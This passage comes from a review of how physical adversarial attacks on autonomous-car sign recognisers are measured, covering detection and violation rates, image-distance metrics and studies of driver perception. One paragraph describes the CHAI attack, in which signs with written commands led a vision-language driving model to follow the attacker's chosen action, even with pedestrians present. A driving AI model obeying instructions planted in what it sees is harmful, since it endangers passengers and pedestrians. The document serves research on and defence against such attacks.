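Results on still images were very different. In one image, YOLOv5 gave the STOP sign with the RP2 pattern a confidence of 0, although it detected the same sign from a moving viewpoint by the 15-metre mark.

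At 36 metres, YOLOv5 failed to detect the STOP sign. Li and colleagues say YOLOv8 detected it in time, though they also describe its scores around that distance as mediocre. The clean sign did no better than the altered ones, so the failure at 36 metres does not show whether the attacks work. The set-up may have mattered more. The videos were 640 pixels wide, and if they covered a 60-degree view, a 915-millimetre sign would be only 14 pixels wide at 36 metres, compared with 34 at 15 metres. The researchers also chose the smallest version of each detector.

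Li and colleagues suggest that a car which first detects the sign less than 36 metres away will brake later than its driver expects. The comparison is not quite fair, because a human driver who has to notice the sign at 36 metres starts braking only about 16 metres from the line. An automated car that waits until 15 metres brakes at almost the same place.

The 36-metre mark matters more for a driver who is supervising the car, because it is the last point at which the driver can notice that the car has not begun to brake and still stop at the line. A driver who waits until 15 metres for the car to brake, and then needs 1.5 seconds to react, will cross the line before touching the brake. Between the two marks, the car may still brake normally, but the driver cannot tell whether it will. Studies with human participants are needed to find out how drivers judge such moments.

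Li and colleagues see their results as agreeing with the 2023 study, but the agreement is loose because they did not simulate tracking or braking, or measure violations. They ran the detectors on recorded video and compared the results with the two marks. Neither altered sign had been designed for YOLOv5 or YOLOv8, so they were testing transfer attacks, whereas the 2023 study mostly tested each attack on the detector it was designed for. Li and colleagues did not test SysAdv patterns.

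### What the simulated car leaves open

The 2023 study deletes sign reports independently in every frame, but real misses tend to come in runs, which can change the violation rate considerably. For example, SysAdv's FTE pattern on YOLO v5 at 30 miles per hour hides the sign in 47.2% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, a stretch the car crosses in about seven frames at 20 frames per second. If the car's tracker needs four detections in a row, as in Baidu Apollo's settings, and the frames are independent, the tracker misses the sign about 80% of the time, which matches the published violation rate. If the sign were instead hidden in either all of those frames or none, the tracker would miss it only about 47% of the time.

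The camera also moved slowly during the recordings. At 30 frames per second, 400 frames over 5 metres take more than 13 seconds, so the measured rates don't account for the blur or vibration of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour.

Wang and colleagues tried three pairs of tracking thresholds and two braking strengths in one set of tests, which used the FTE attack against YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour.

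| Thresholds (H, R) | Original, 6.0 m/s² | Original, 3.4 m/s² | SysAdv, 6.0 m/s² | SysAdv, 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 5 | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 4, 40 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

SysAdv did well throughout. But the finding that older attacks cause no violations holds only when the car brakes hard. With gentler braking, the original pattern caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs. Some of these violations might have happened without the attack, since the car would need 36 metres to stop at 3.4 m/s², and YOLO v5 found the clean sign in only 25.3% of frames between 35 and 40 metres. The study gives no results for the clean sign at that braking rate.

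The rates of 20% to 50% are also lower than the formula would give. YOLO v5 never found the altered sign beyond 35 metres and rarely found it beyond 30, so a car that needs 36 metres to stop should have crossed the line almost every time. Perhaps the simulated car sometimes braked harder than 3.4 m/s², or was travelling below 35 miles per hour when it began to brake.

A yes-or-no score also does not measure how serious a violation is. Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles per hour starts braking 12 metres before the stop line, at 6.0 m/s². It crosses the line at about 13 miles per hour, while a car that never detects the sign crosses it at 30. Each counts as one violation, though the second is far more dangerous. Detections inside the braking distance cannot prevent a violation, but they can make it much less severe, so researchers should also report the speed at the line.

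Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on a real vehicle remains unknown and that SysAdv assumes full knowledge of the detector. Their simulated car used one planner and relied only on camera detections of the sign, whereas a production car might have other reasons to stop. More simulated runs would not resolve these limitations, because every run uses the same few recordings of the same printed signs.

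### When the model reads the sign correctly

Some newer driving systems choose the car's next action with a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and answers in words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attack such systems with signs that carry readable instructions, such as "Proceed" or "Turn left", and count a success when the model chooses the action the attacker wanted. On DriveLM, a driving system that they ran with GPT-4o, the model chose that action in 81.8% of tests, compared with 6.2% without the attack, and the rate was almost the same on images they had not used to design the signs. In one example, the model chose to turn left although it had recognised pedestrians on the crossing. A sign detection score would miss this failure, because the model reads the text correctly and then wrongly follows it. The 81.8% is not a violation rate either, because the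 text was inserted digitally into still images and no car moved. Burbano and colleagues tried printed signs only with a small robot car, where GPT-4o chose to drive on towards an obstacle in 88% to 93% of tests, compared with 4% without a sign.

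## Do the scores reflect what human drivers see?

No person takes part in measuring frame rates or violation rates, yet a physical adversarial attack must, by definition, leave people able to read the scene correctly. Researchers often claim that their attack meets this condition without testing it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks of all kinds. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested detectors at the 15-metre and 36-metre marks.) Twenty papers called their attack natural or stealthy, and 11 of those reported no experiment to support the claim. *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World* lists two papers by Eykholt and colleagues among those that made the claim without a test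 on people.

### Four questions about the driver

The vague claim that "the driver does not notice" breaks down into four questions, and each needs its own measurement:

- Reading: does the driver still read the sign correctly?
- Noticing: does the driver see that someone has altered it?
- Suspicion: does the driver think that the alteration is unusual or malicious?
- Foresight: does the driver expect the car to get the sign wrong?

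A success rate can't be used to answer any of these questions. If four alterations each hid a STOP sign from a recogniser in 85% of frames, the answers could still differ completely, as this invented table illustrates.

| Alteration | Reads STOP | Notices | Suspects | Expects the car to err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn bin bag over the sign | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faint printed pattern | Yes | No | No | No |
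| Stickers that resemble graffiti | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Poster of brightly coloured noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the first answer determines whether the alteration counts as an adversarial attack. The second and third affect how long the alteration stays in place before someone reports it. The fourth matters most for a driver who supervises the car, and it depends on both the driver's eyesight and their knowledge of the software.

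The first requirement of an appearing attack is that people do not take the object for a real sign.

### How image-distance measures work

Many papers calculate how much an attack changes the image instead of asking people what they see. They treat a small change as evidence that people will not notice it.

The simplest measures are pixel norms. If dᵢ is the change in pixel i, then

Lₚ = (|d₁|ᵖ + |d₂|ᵖ + … + |dₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

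L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes. L2 squares them first, so it gives more weight to large changes. L∞ is the largest single change.

In a grey image of 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, one attack could change every pixel by 0.02, while another could turn 200 white pixels black in a square about 14 pixels wide. Both have an L1 of 200, so by that measure they are equally visible, although most people would see the square at once and might never see the noise. The L2 is 2 for the noise and 14.1 for the square, and the L∞ is 0.02 for the noise and 1 for the square. A related measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), converts the average squared change into decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. The PSNR is 34 decibels for the noise and 17 for the square.

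Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for one window is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ ÷ (μₓ² + μᵧ²)) × (2σₓᵧ ÷ (σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is the average brightness of each window, σ² its variance, and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two. Identical windows score 1. If a shadow halves every pixel value, both factors are 0.8 and the score drops to 0.64. Yet drivers see signs in the shade every day and would not call them altered.

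Learned perceptual distance (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained on photographs and compares the network's internal responses, weighted to match people's judgements of similarity. It is less affected by small shifts that change many pixels but hardly change the picture. However, adversarial patterns are designed to disturb the responses of neural networks, so they may distort this measure too.

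All these calculations compare the altered image with the clean one. Drivers compare the sign with other signs they remember, some of them faded, dirty or covered in stickers, because they never see the two versions side by side.

Distance also affects what a driver can see. A person with normal eyesight can separate details about one sixtieth of a degree apart, which is 12 millimetres at 40 metres and 3 millimetres at 10 metres. Noise with a grain of 5 millimetres therefore blurs into the red background until the car is about 17 metres away, while a 25-centimetre sticker can be visible from much farther away. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers the last 10 metres in three quarters of a second, and the driver may be watching the junction by then. A score computed from one sharp, close-up image does not account for these limits on what the driver sees.

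### Avara's virtual drive

*Avara* tests how people respond in a simulated moving car. Participants wear a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker, and the system records their eye movements and actions 90 times per second. They brake, steer and take over with hand controllers because a steering wheel would have made the platform more expensive.

The car drives itself at 30 miles per hour through a suburb with no other traffic and comes to three STOP signs. The first is normal, the second dirty and the third adversarial. A script makes the car stop at the first two and ignore the third, so no recogniser runs during the test. Participants may take over at any time. The researchers tell them the study is about the usability of a self-driving car, to avoid alerting them to the attack.

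The main study recruited 89 people with US driving licences, all but six of them aged 35 or under. The paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 60 in its introduction and 91 in its count for the first drive. The altered signs came from five attacks. RP2, FTE and SLAP (Lovisotto and colleagues' projection attack) each supplied one sign. ShadowAttack, which imitates a shadow on the sign, supplied three of different strengths. FGSM, a digital attack that adds faint noise, supplied two.

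The researchers measured awareness in three ways:

- a survey rating of how abnormal each sign looked, from 1 (normal) to 5 (very abnormal)
- the average length of a fixation, a period in which the eyes rest on one point
- the share of participants who took over before the sign

They had also measured how far the eyes jumped between fixations, but dropped this measure because it did not correlate with the survey ratings. Fixation length did correlate with the ratings, at 0.56. That supports using fixation length, although choosing the eye measure that agrees best with the survey makes the agreement look stronger.

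| Measure | Dirty sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormality rating | 2.28 | 3.60 |
| Average fixation length (no unit given) | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Takeover measure | 0.16 | 0.69 |

Participants evidently responded more to the altered signs than to the dirty one. The car's behaviour probably explains little of the difference in early takeovers. With its default braking of 10 m/s², it needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour, so it could behave identically at all three signs until it was that close. But the altered sign always came third, so the study cannot separate the effect of the alteration from the effect of the sign's position. The researchers chose this order because, in a first pilot where the altered sign came second, many participants became more cautious at the next junction after the car failed to stop.

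The takeover figures also conflict. The paper reports takeover rates of 81% for ShadowAttack, 70% for FGSM, 58% for FTE and 52% for SLAP, but also states that only 37 participants, or 42%, took over on the first drive. If the groups for each sign were of similar size, the overall rate would be about 52% even if nobody had taken over at the RP2 sign. The paper also gives a second definition of takeover, based on when the driver braked relative to the sign, which could include people who reacted after passing it.

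A second pilot study gave perhaps the clearest evidence that visibility depends on driving conditions. Many participants could not make out the surface of the altered sign in dim light, and often braked when they saw a red octagon without studying it. The researchers then brightened the scene, changed the weather and lowered the speed from 45 to 30 miles per hour. These changes would not have affected the image files' distance scores.

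### Does Avara refute the image measures?

*Avara* mainly argues that current imperceptibility metrics do not capture what drivers perceive. The researchers correlated each awareness measure with L1, L2, average structural similarity (ASS), and perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD), which gives more weight to changes in smooth areas, where people see them more easily.

| Awareness measure | L1 | L2 | ASS | PSD |
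|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality rating | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fixation length | −0.11 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Takeover | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

No image measure correlates strongly with all three. However, the paper gives no p-values, and the test used only eight altered images. If each image contributed one average, a rank correlation would need an absolute value above about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and none has one. If the correlations used individual participants' responses instead, the threshold would be lower, but the responses would still concern only eight signs.

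The directions of the correlations are also puzzling. A negative correlation between the abnormality rating and structural similarity makes sense, because a less similar sign should look less normal. But negative correlations with L1, L2 and PSD would mean that bigger changes looked more normal. The survey asked people to rate each sign's "normality", so some may have used the scale backwards, which could explain the result.

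Comparing SLAP with ShadowAttack shows the limits of PSD more clearly than the correlations do. SLAP had by far the highest PSD, at 1.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.12 to 0.21 for the three ShadowAttack signs. Participants looked longer at SLAP, as PSD would predict, but they took over more often for ShadowAttack. One participant described "a big black hole" on the sign and guessed that it was broken. A single distance score cannot predict both whether drivers notice a pattern and whether they act on it if the attacks rank differently on the two.

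The experiment therefore gives no reason to rely on image measures to predict what drivers notice, although it does not prove that the measures are useless for this purpose. Tests on many more signs would be needed to show that a low score means drivers will not notice an attack.

Participants then had a short lesson on adversarial attacks, with example images, and drove again. Takeovers rose from 37 to 57, and the number who correctly named the junction where the car had behaved abnormally rose from 57 to 75. The lesson may have helped, but participants had also driven the route before and already knew that the car might fail at the third sign. A control group that drove twice without the lesson would separate the two effects.

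### How natural do attacks look?

Eight images are too few to test an automatic score. Li and colleagues used 2,688, though these show painted cars instead of road signs. They rendered a car in the CARLA simulator with five kinds of attack pattern, with an ordinary painted design and with no pattern, and varied the background, lighting, viewing angle and distance (5, 8 or 10 metres).

In one study, 126 people recruited on a university campus, with an average age of 22, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They then rated how natural each one looked, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Even the most natural-looking attack averaged only 2.77, well below the clean car's 3.93.

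The ratings measure something broader than suspicion. According to Li and colleagues, the instructions asked whether the picture looked natural and beautiful in a real-world setting, so a harmless paint job could lose points for being ugly. Raters also disagreed a good deal, with an intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, of 0.22. It rose to 0.34 after the researchers removed the least consistent ratings. If 0.34 applies to single ratings, the average of ten would have a reliability of about 0.84, so the benchmark can rank images fairly well but cannot predict how one particular driver will react.

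The researchers also used these ratings to train a network, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), which predicts how people's ratings of an image would be spread over the five levels. Its training rewards it for concentrating on the areas where people looked. The table shows the rank correlation between each automatic score and the human ratings. For the middle column, the researchers repeatedly trained DPA with one type of pattern left out, then tested it on that type. The last column uses 504 photographs of a toy car with printed patterns stuck to it.

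| Score | Simulated cars | Simulated cars, unfamiliar patterns | Photographs of a toy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Li and colleagues advise against using SSIM and LPIPS to measure the naturalness of physical attacks, and the results support this advice. LPIPS is nearly useless on the simulated cars, and its relationship with human ratings reverses on the photographs. But DPA's advantage over SSIM shrinks from 0.29 on familiar patterns to 0.09 on unfamiliar ones and 0.07 on photographs. Road signs would also be a new kind of object for DPA, so anyone applying it to them would need fresh human ratings to check the results.

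In the study, cars also looked more natural from farther away and in better light, and changing the viewing conditions alone improved naturalness by up to 35%. One attack, UPC, looked more natural than another, AdvCam, overall, but less natural at 10 metres. A small rating experiment that tests stealth with one photograph per attack could therefore mislead, because the choice of distance could determine which attack ranks higher.

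### When people read the fake sign too

DiffSign, the appearing attack by Ma and colleagues from November 2025, is designed from the start to look ordinary. A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, such as a STOP sign with a painted ghost in place of the word. Software then adjusts the picture until YOLO v5 detects a STOP sign, while a second model checks that the picture still matches the description of the ghost.

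Its average physical success rate is 83.3%, measured per frame on 60-centimetre posters at distances up to 30 metres, from several angles and in three kinds of light. That figure combines the results for two false signs. The false speed limit worked in 97% to 99% of frames in all three kinds of light. The false STOP sign worked in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day and 74.7% on a cloudy day, but a weak result at night lowered its average to about 69%.

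Ma and colleagues showed 121 participants still images and asked whether each image contained a real sign of the given type and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. They tested versions of NDD, an earlier attack that also uses a text-to-image model, with and without the word "STOP".

| Image | Saw a real sign | Thought it likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90% | Not reported |
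| NDD without the word | 26% | 18% |
| NDD with the word | 68% | 63% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| FTE | Not reported | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

DiffSign and the older SIB did equally well on the first question, since only 21% took each for a real sign. In the second column, DiffSign beats every attack except NDD with the word, with 41% thinking its images likely in daily life. It is hard to say whether that is high, because the study has no figure for an ordinary advertisement or genuine street art.

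The two columns also don't show how many people gave both of the answers an attacker wants. If 79% saw no real sign and 41% found the image plausible, anywhere from 20% to 41% could have given both answers.

The version of NDD with the word shows why success has to be judged against what people see. In digital tests on eight detectors, adding "STOP" raised the attack's average success rate from 15.3% to 45.8%. It also raised the share of people who saw a real sign from 26% to 68%. Much of the improvement came from making the object more like a STOP sign. At its limit, this method produces a perfect copy, which would fool every detector and every driver. Putting up such a copy could be dangerous and illegal, but a recogniser that reported a STOP sign would be correct.

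Whether people can read the word is an imperfect test, though, because a driver can read "STOP" on a cyclist's T-shirt and know that it is not an instruction to traffic. If the car brakes for the T-shirt, the recogniser has made a mistake that the driver did not. Ma and colleagues were right to ask whether people saw a real sign, and a driving test could also record whether they would obey it.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the description of a STOP sign, generated three images for each version, and showed them to 100 people.

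| Feature removed | Detector reports STOP | People recognise STOP | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 62% | 35% | 27 |
| Colour | 69% | 28% | 41 |
| Text | 82% | 19% | 63 |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% | 34 |
| All four | 54% | 16% | 38 |

Removing the text barely affected the detector compared with people, who rely heavily on the word. Three images per version is a small sample for drawing general conclusions about human vision. Still, the gap between the two rates is more useful than either rate alone, because it measures how far the detector and human readers disagree.

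### Do drivers foresee the car's mistake?

An attentive driver can correct a recogniser's mistake, but only if the driver realises in time that the car has made one or is about to. In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) summarise their group's 2022 study, in which participants saw a STOP sign with a visible physical attack and overestimated how well AI would classify it. That study used only one type of sign and one attack, so the researchers followed it with a larger survey.

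They recruited 230 people online and analysed the answers of 166 after excluding those who had no driving licence, failed attention checks or appeared to have used automated tools. Participants saw 22 images of 11 types of sign, each in four versions: the original, one with faint digital noise, one with a visible physical attack, and one with its pixels scrambled. For each image, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it showed the named sign and that current AI would classify it as that sign.

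| Version | Average agreement, people and AI combined |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 |
| Faint noise | 6.16 |
| Visible physical attack | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | 2.54 |

Participants thought neither attack affected them or the AI. Over all versions, they rated themselves only slightly higher than the AI, at 5.33 against 5.18. They were no more wary of the visible attack than of the other, though Garcia and colleagues had expected them to be. Participants did expect the AI to fail on scrambled images, which they could not read either. This suggests that people judge how hard an image is for a computer by how hard it is for them.

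The researchers conclude that people overtrust the AI, because it should classify no signs correctly under these attacks. That expectation comes from tests on particular research models. The survey did not explain what "current AI technology" meant, and a participant who was thinking of a production car might have been right, since the attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, car and sign in the roof-top tests by Wang and colleagues. The survey is better evidence that people do not know about this weakness than that they would misjudge a particular car.

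In a 2023 workshop paper, *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong used moving images as well as still ones. Their 100 participants, all car owners in the United States, first rated still images of a clean STOP sign and one altered with the ShapeShifter pattern. They agreed less strongly that the altered image showed a STOP sign, and also expected the AI to do worse on it. On average, though, they still leaned towards thinking the AI would recognise it.

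Fifty-seven of the participants then watched an 11-second video in which a simulated car failed to recognise an altered sign and overshot it. When asked what had happened, 54 answered that the car had stopped at the sign. Thirteen said that it had not stopped or that a human had intervened (the researchers could assign one answer to several categories). Only three mentioned anything wrong with the sign.

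The other 43 participants saw a different attack, in which a dirty patch on the road made the car swerve into a truck. Twenty-eight of them blamed a fault or confusion in the AI, and several thought the patch was ice. People therefore readily noticed a failure that ended in a crash, but did not attribute it to an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that overshooting a STOP sign attracted less attention because human drivers do it so often. They also acknowledge that the sign's size and angle in the video may have made the alteration hard to see.

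When asked what information would help them, 20 of the 57 said they wanted the car to point out the STOP sign. Some production cars already do this with a dashboard icon. If the icon does not appear, a driver who knows to look for it could realize that the car has missed the sign.

### Still images against driving tasks

In *Avara*, 57 of 91 participants correctly named the junction where the car misbehaved, whereas at most 13 of 57 in the video study realised that the car had not stopped by itself. The virtual drive may have been more convincing, but its participants had also just seen the car stop correctly at two other signs. In addition, the survey asked them directly whether the car had behaved strangely and where, while the video study asked an open question. People are more likely to report a problem when the question suggests that there was one, so the difference does not measure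 the benefit of virtual reality.

Online images are a good way to test whether people read a sign correctly. They are cheap, so researchers can test many signs, distances and lighting conditions, and they can show each image for a fraction of a second to imitate a glance. Researchers should ask people to name the sign without help, because supplying the name makes it easy to agree. Garcia and colleagues gave the correct name in every statement, which could hide a sign that people would misread on the road.

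Tests with still images probably overstate how often drivers would notice an altered sign or find it suspicious. The participant has nothing else to do, sees the sign large and sharp, and may have seen the clean version a moment earlier. But drivers see the sign grow over several seconds and can look again if something seems odd. Only testing the same signs both in still images and while people drive would show which effect is greater.

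Measuring foresight requires a driving task, because it depends on when the driver acts. At 30 miles per hour, a supervising driver has to react at least about 36 metres before the line, so a study should record the distance at which each takeover happens as well as the number of takeovers. *Avara* tracks the car's position throughout and could report these distances with little extra work.

### A score for people and machines together

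A combined score can start from the definition of the attack. For a hiding or misclassification attack, calculate for each scene

combined success = recogniser's failure rate × share of people who read the sign correctly

and average over all scenes. For an appearing attack, the recogniser's failure is reporting the false sign, and the second factor is the share of people who do not take the object for a real one.

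The multiplication has to be done for each scene before the results are averaged. Suppose that a recogniser and people both always read an altered sign by day and never at night, and that half the scenes are at night. The recogniser's failure rate and people's success rate both average 50%, and multiplying these averages gives a combined attack success of 25%. Multiplying scene by scene gives zero, because the recogniser fails only when people fail too.

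Ma and colleagues did not publish results for each scene, but their averages give a rough idea of how such a score would change a comparison. The detector rates come from digital tests on eight detectors.

| Attack | Detectors report STOP | People see no real sign | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDD without the word | 15.3% | 74% | 11% |
| NDD with the word | 45.8% | 32% | 15% |
| SIB | 17.0% | 79% | 13% |
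| DiffSign | 82.7% | 79% | 65% |

NDD with the word seems three times as strong as NDD without it on detector results alone, but the two are almost equal in the last column. A genuine STOP sign that every detector found would score 10%, because one person in ten did not see a real sign in that image. Three of the four attacks therefore score little higher than a genuine sign, and only DiffSign scores clearly higher. Any paper that used this score would also need to report the genuine sign's score.

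For a car with a supervising driver, the outcome also depends on whether the driver steps in:

chance of a violation = chance that the car fails × chance that the driver does not intervene in time, given that it fails

An attack might make the car miss the sign on 45% of approaches, which is about the SysHA of SIB on the detector it was designed for. If 42% of drivers intervene in time, as in Avara's first drive, the chance of a violation is 26%. If 64% do, as after the lesson, it is 16%. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different signs and some of the takeovers may have been too late. But it shows that driver training could reduce the danger of an attack by more than a third without changing its success rate against the software.

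Noticing and suspicion are better reported in separate columns than added to the score. Adding them would require deciding how to weigh drivers' suspicion against machine success, and the right weighting differs between a projector that runs for ten seconds and a sticker that has to stay up for months. Each column also needs a control, as success rates do. If 60% of drivers notice an adversarial sticker and 55% notice an ordinary one of the same size, the adversarial pattern makes the sticker only slightly more noticeable. Researchers could obtain these figures by showing the recogniser and the participants the same filmed or simulated approaches, with clean, dirty and altered signs in random order.
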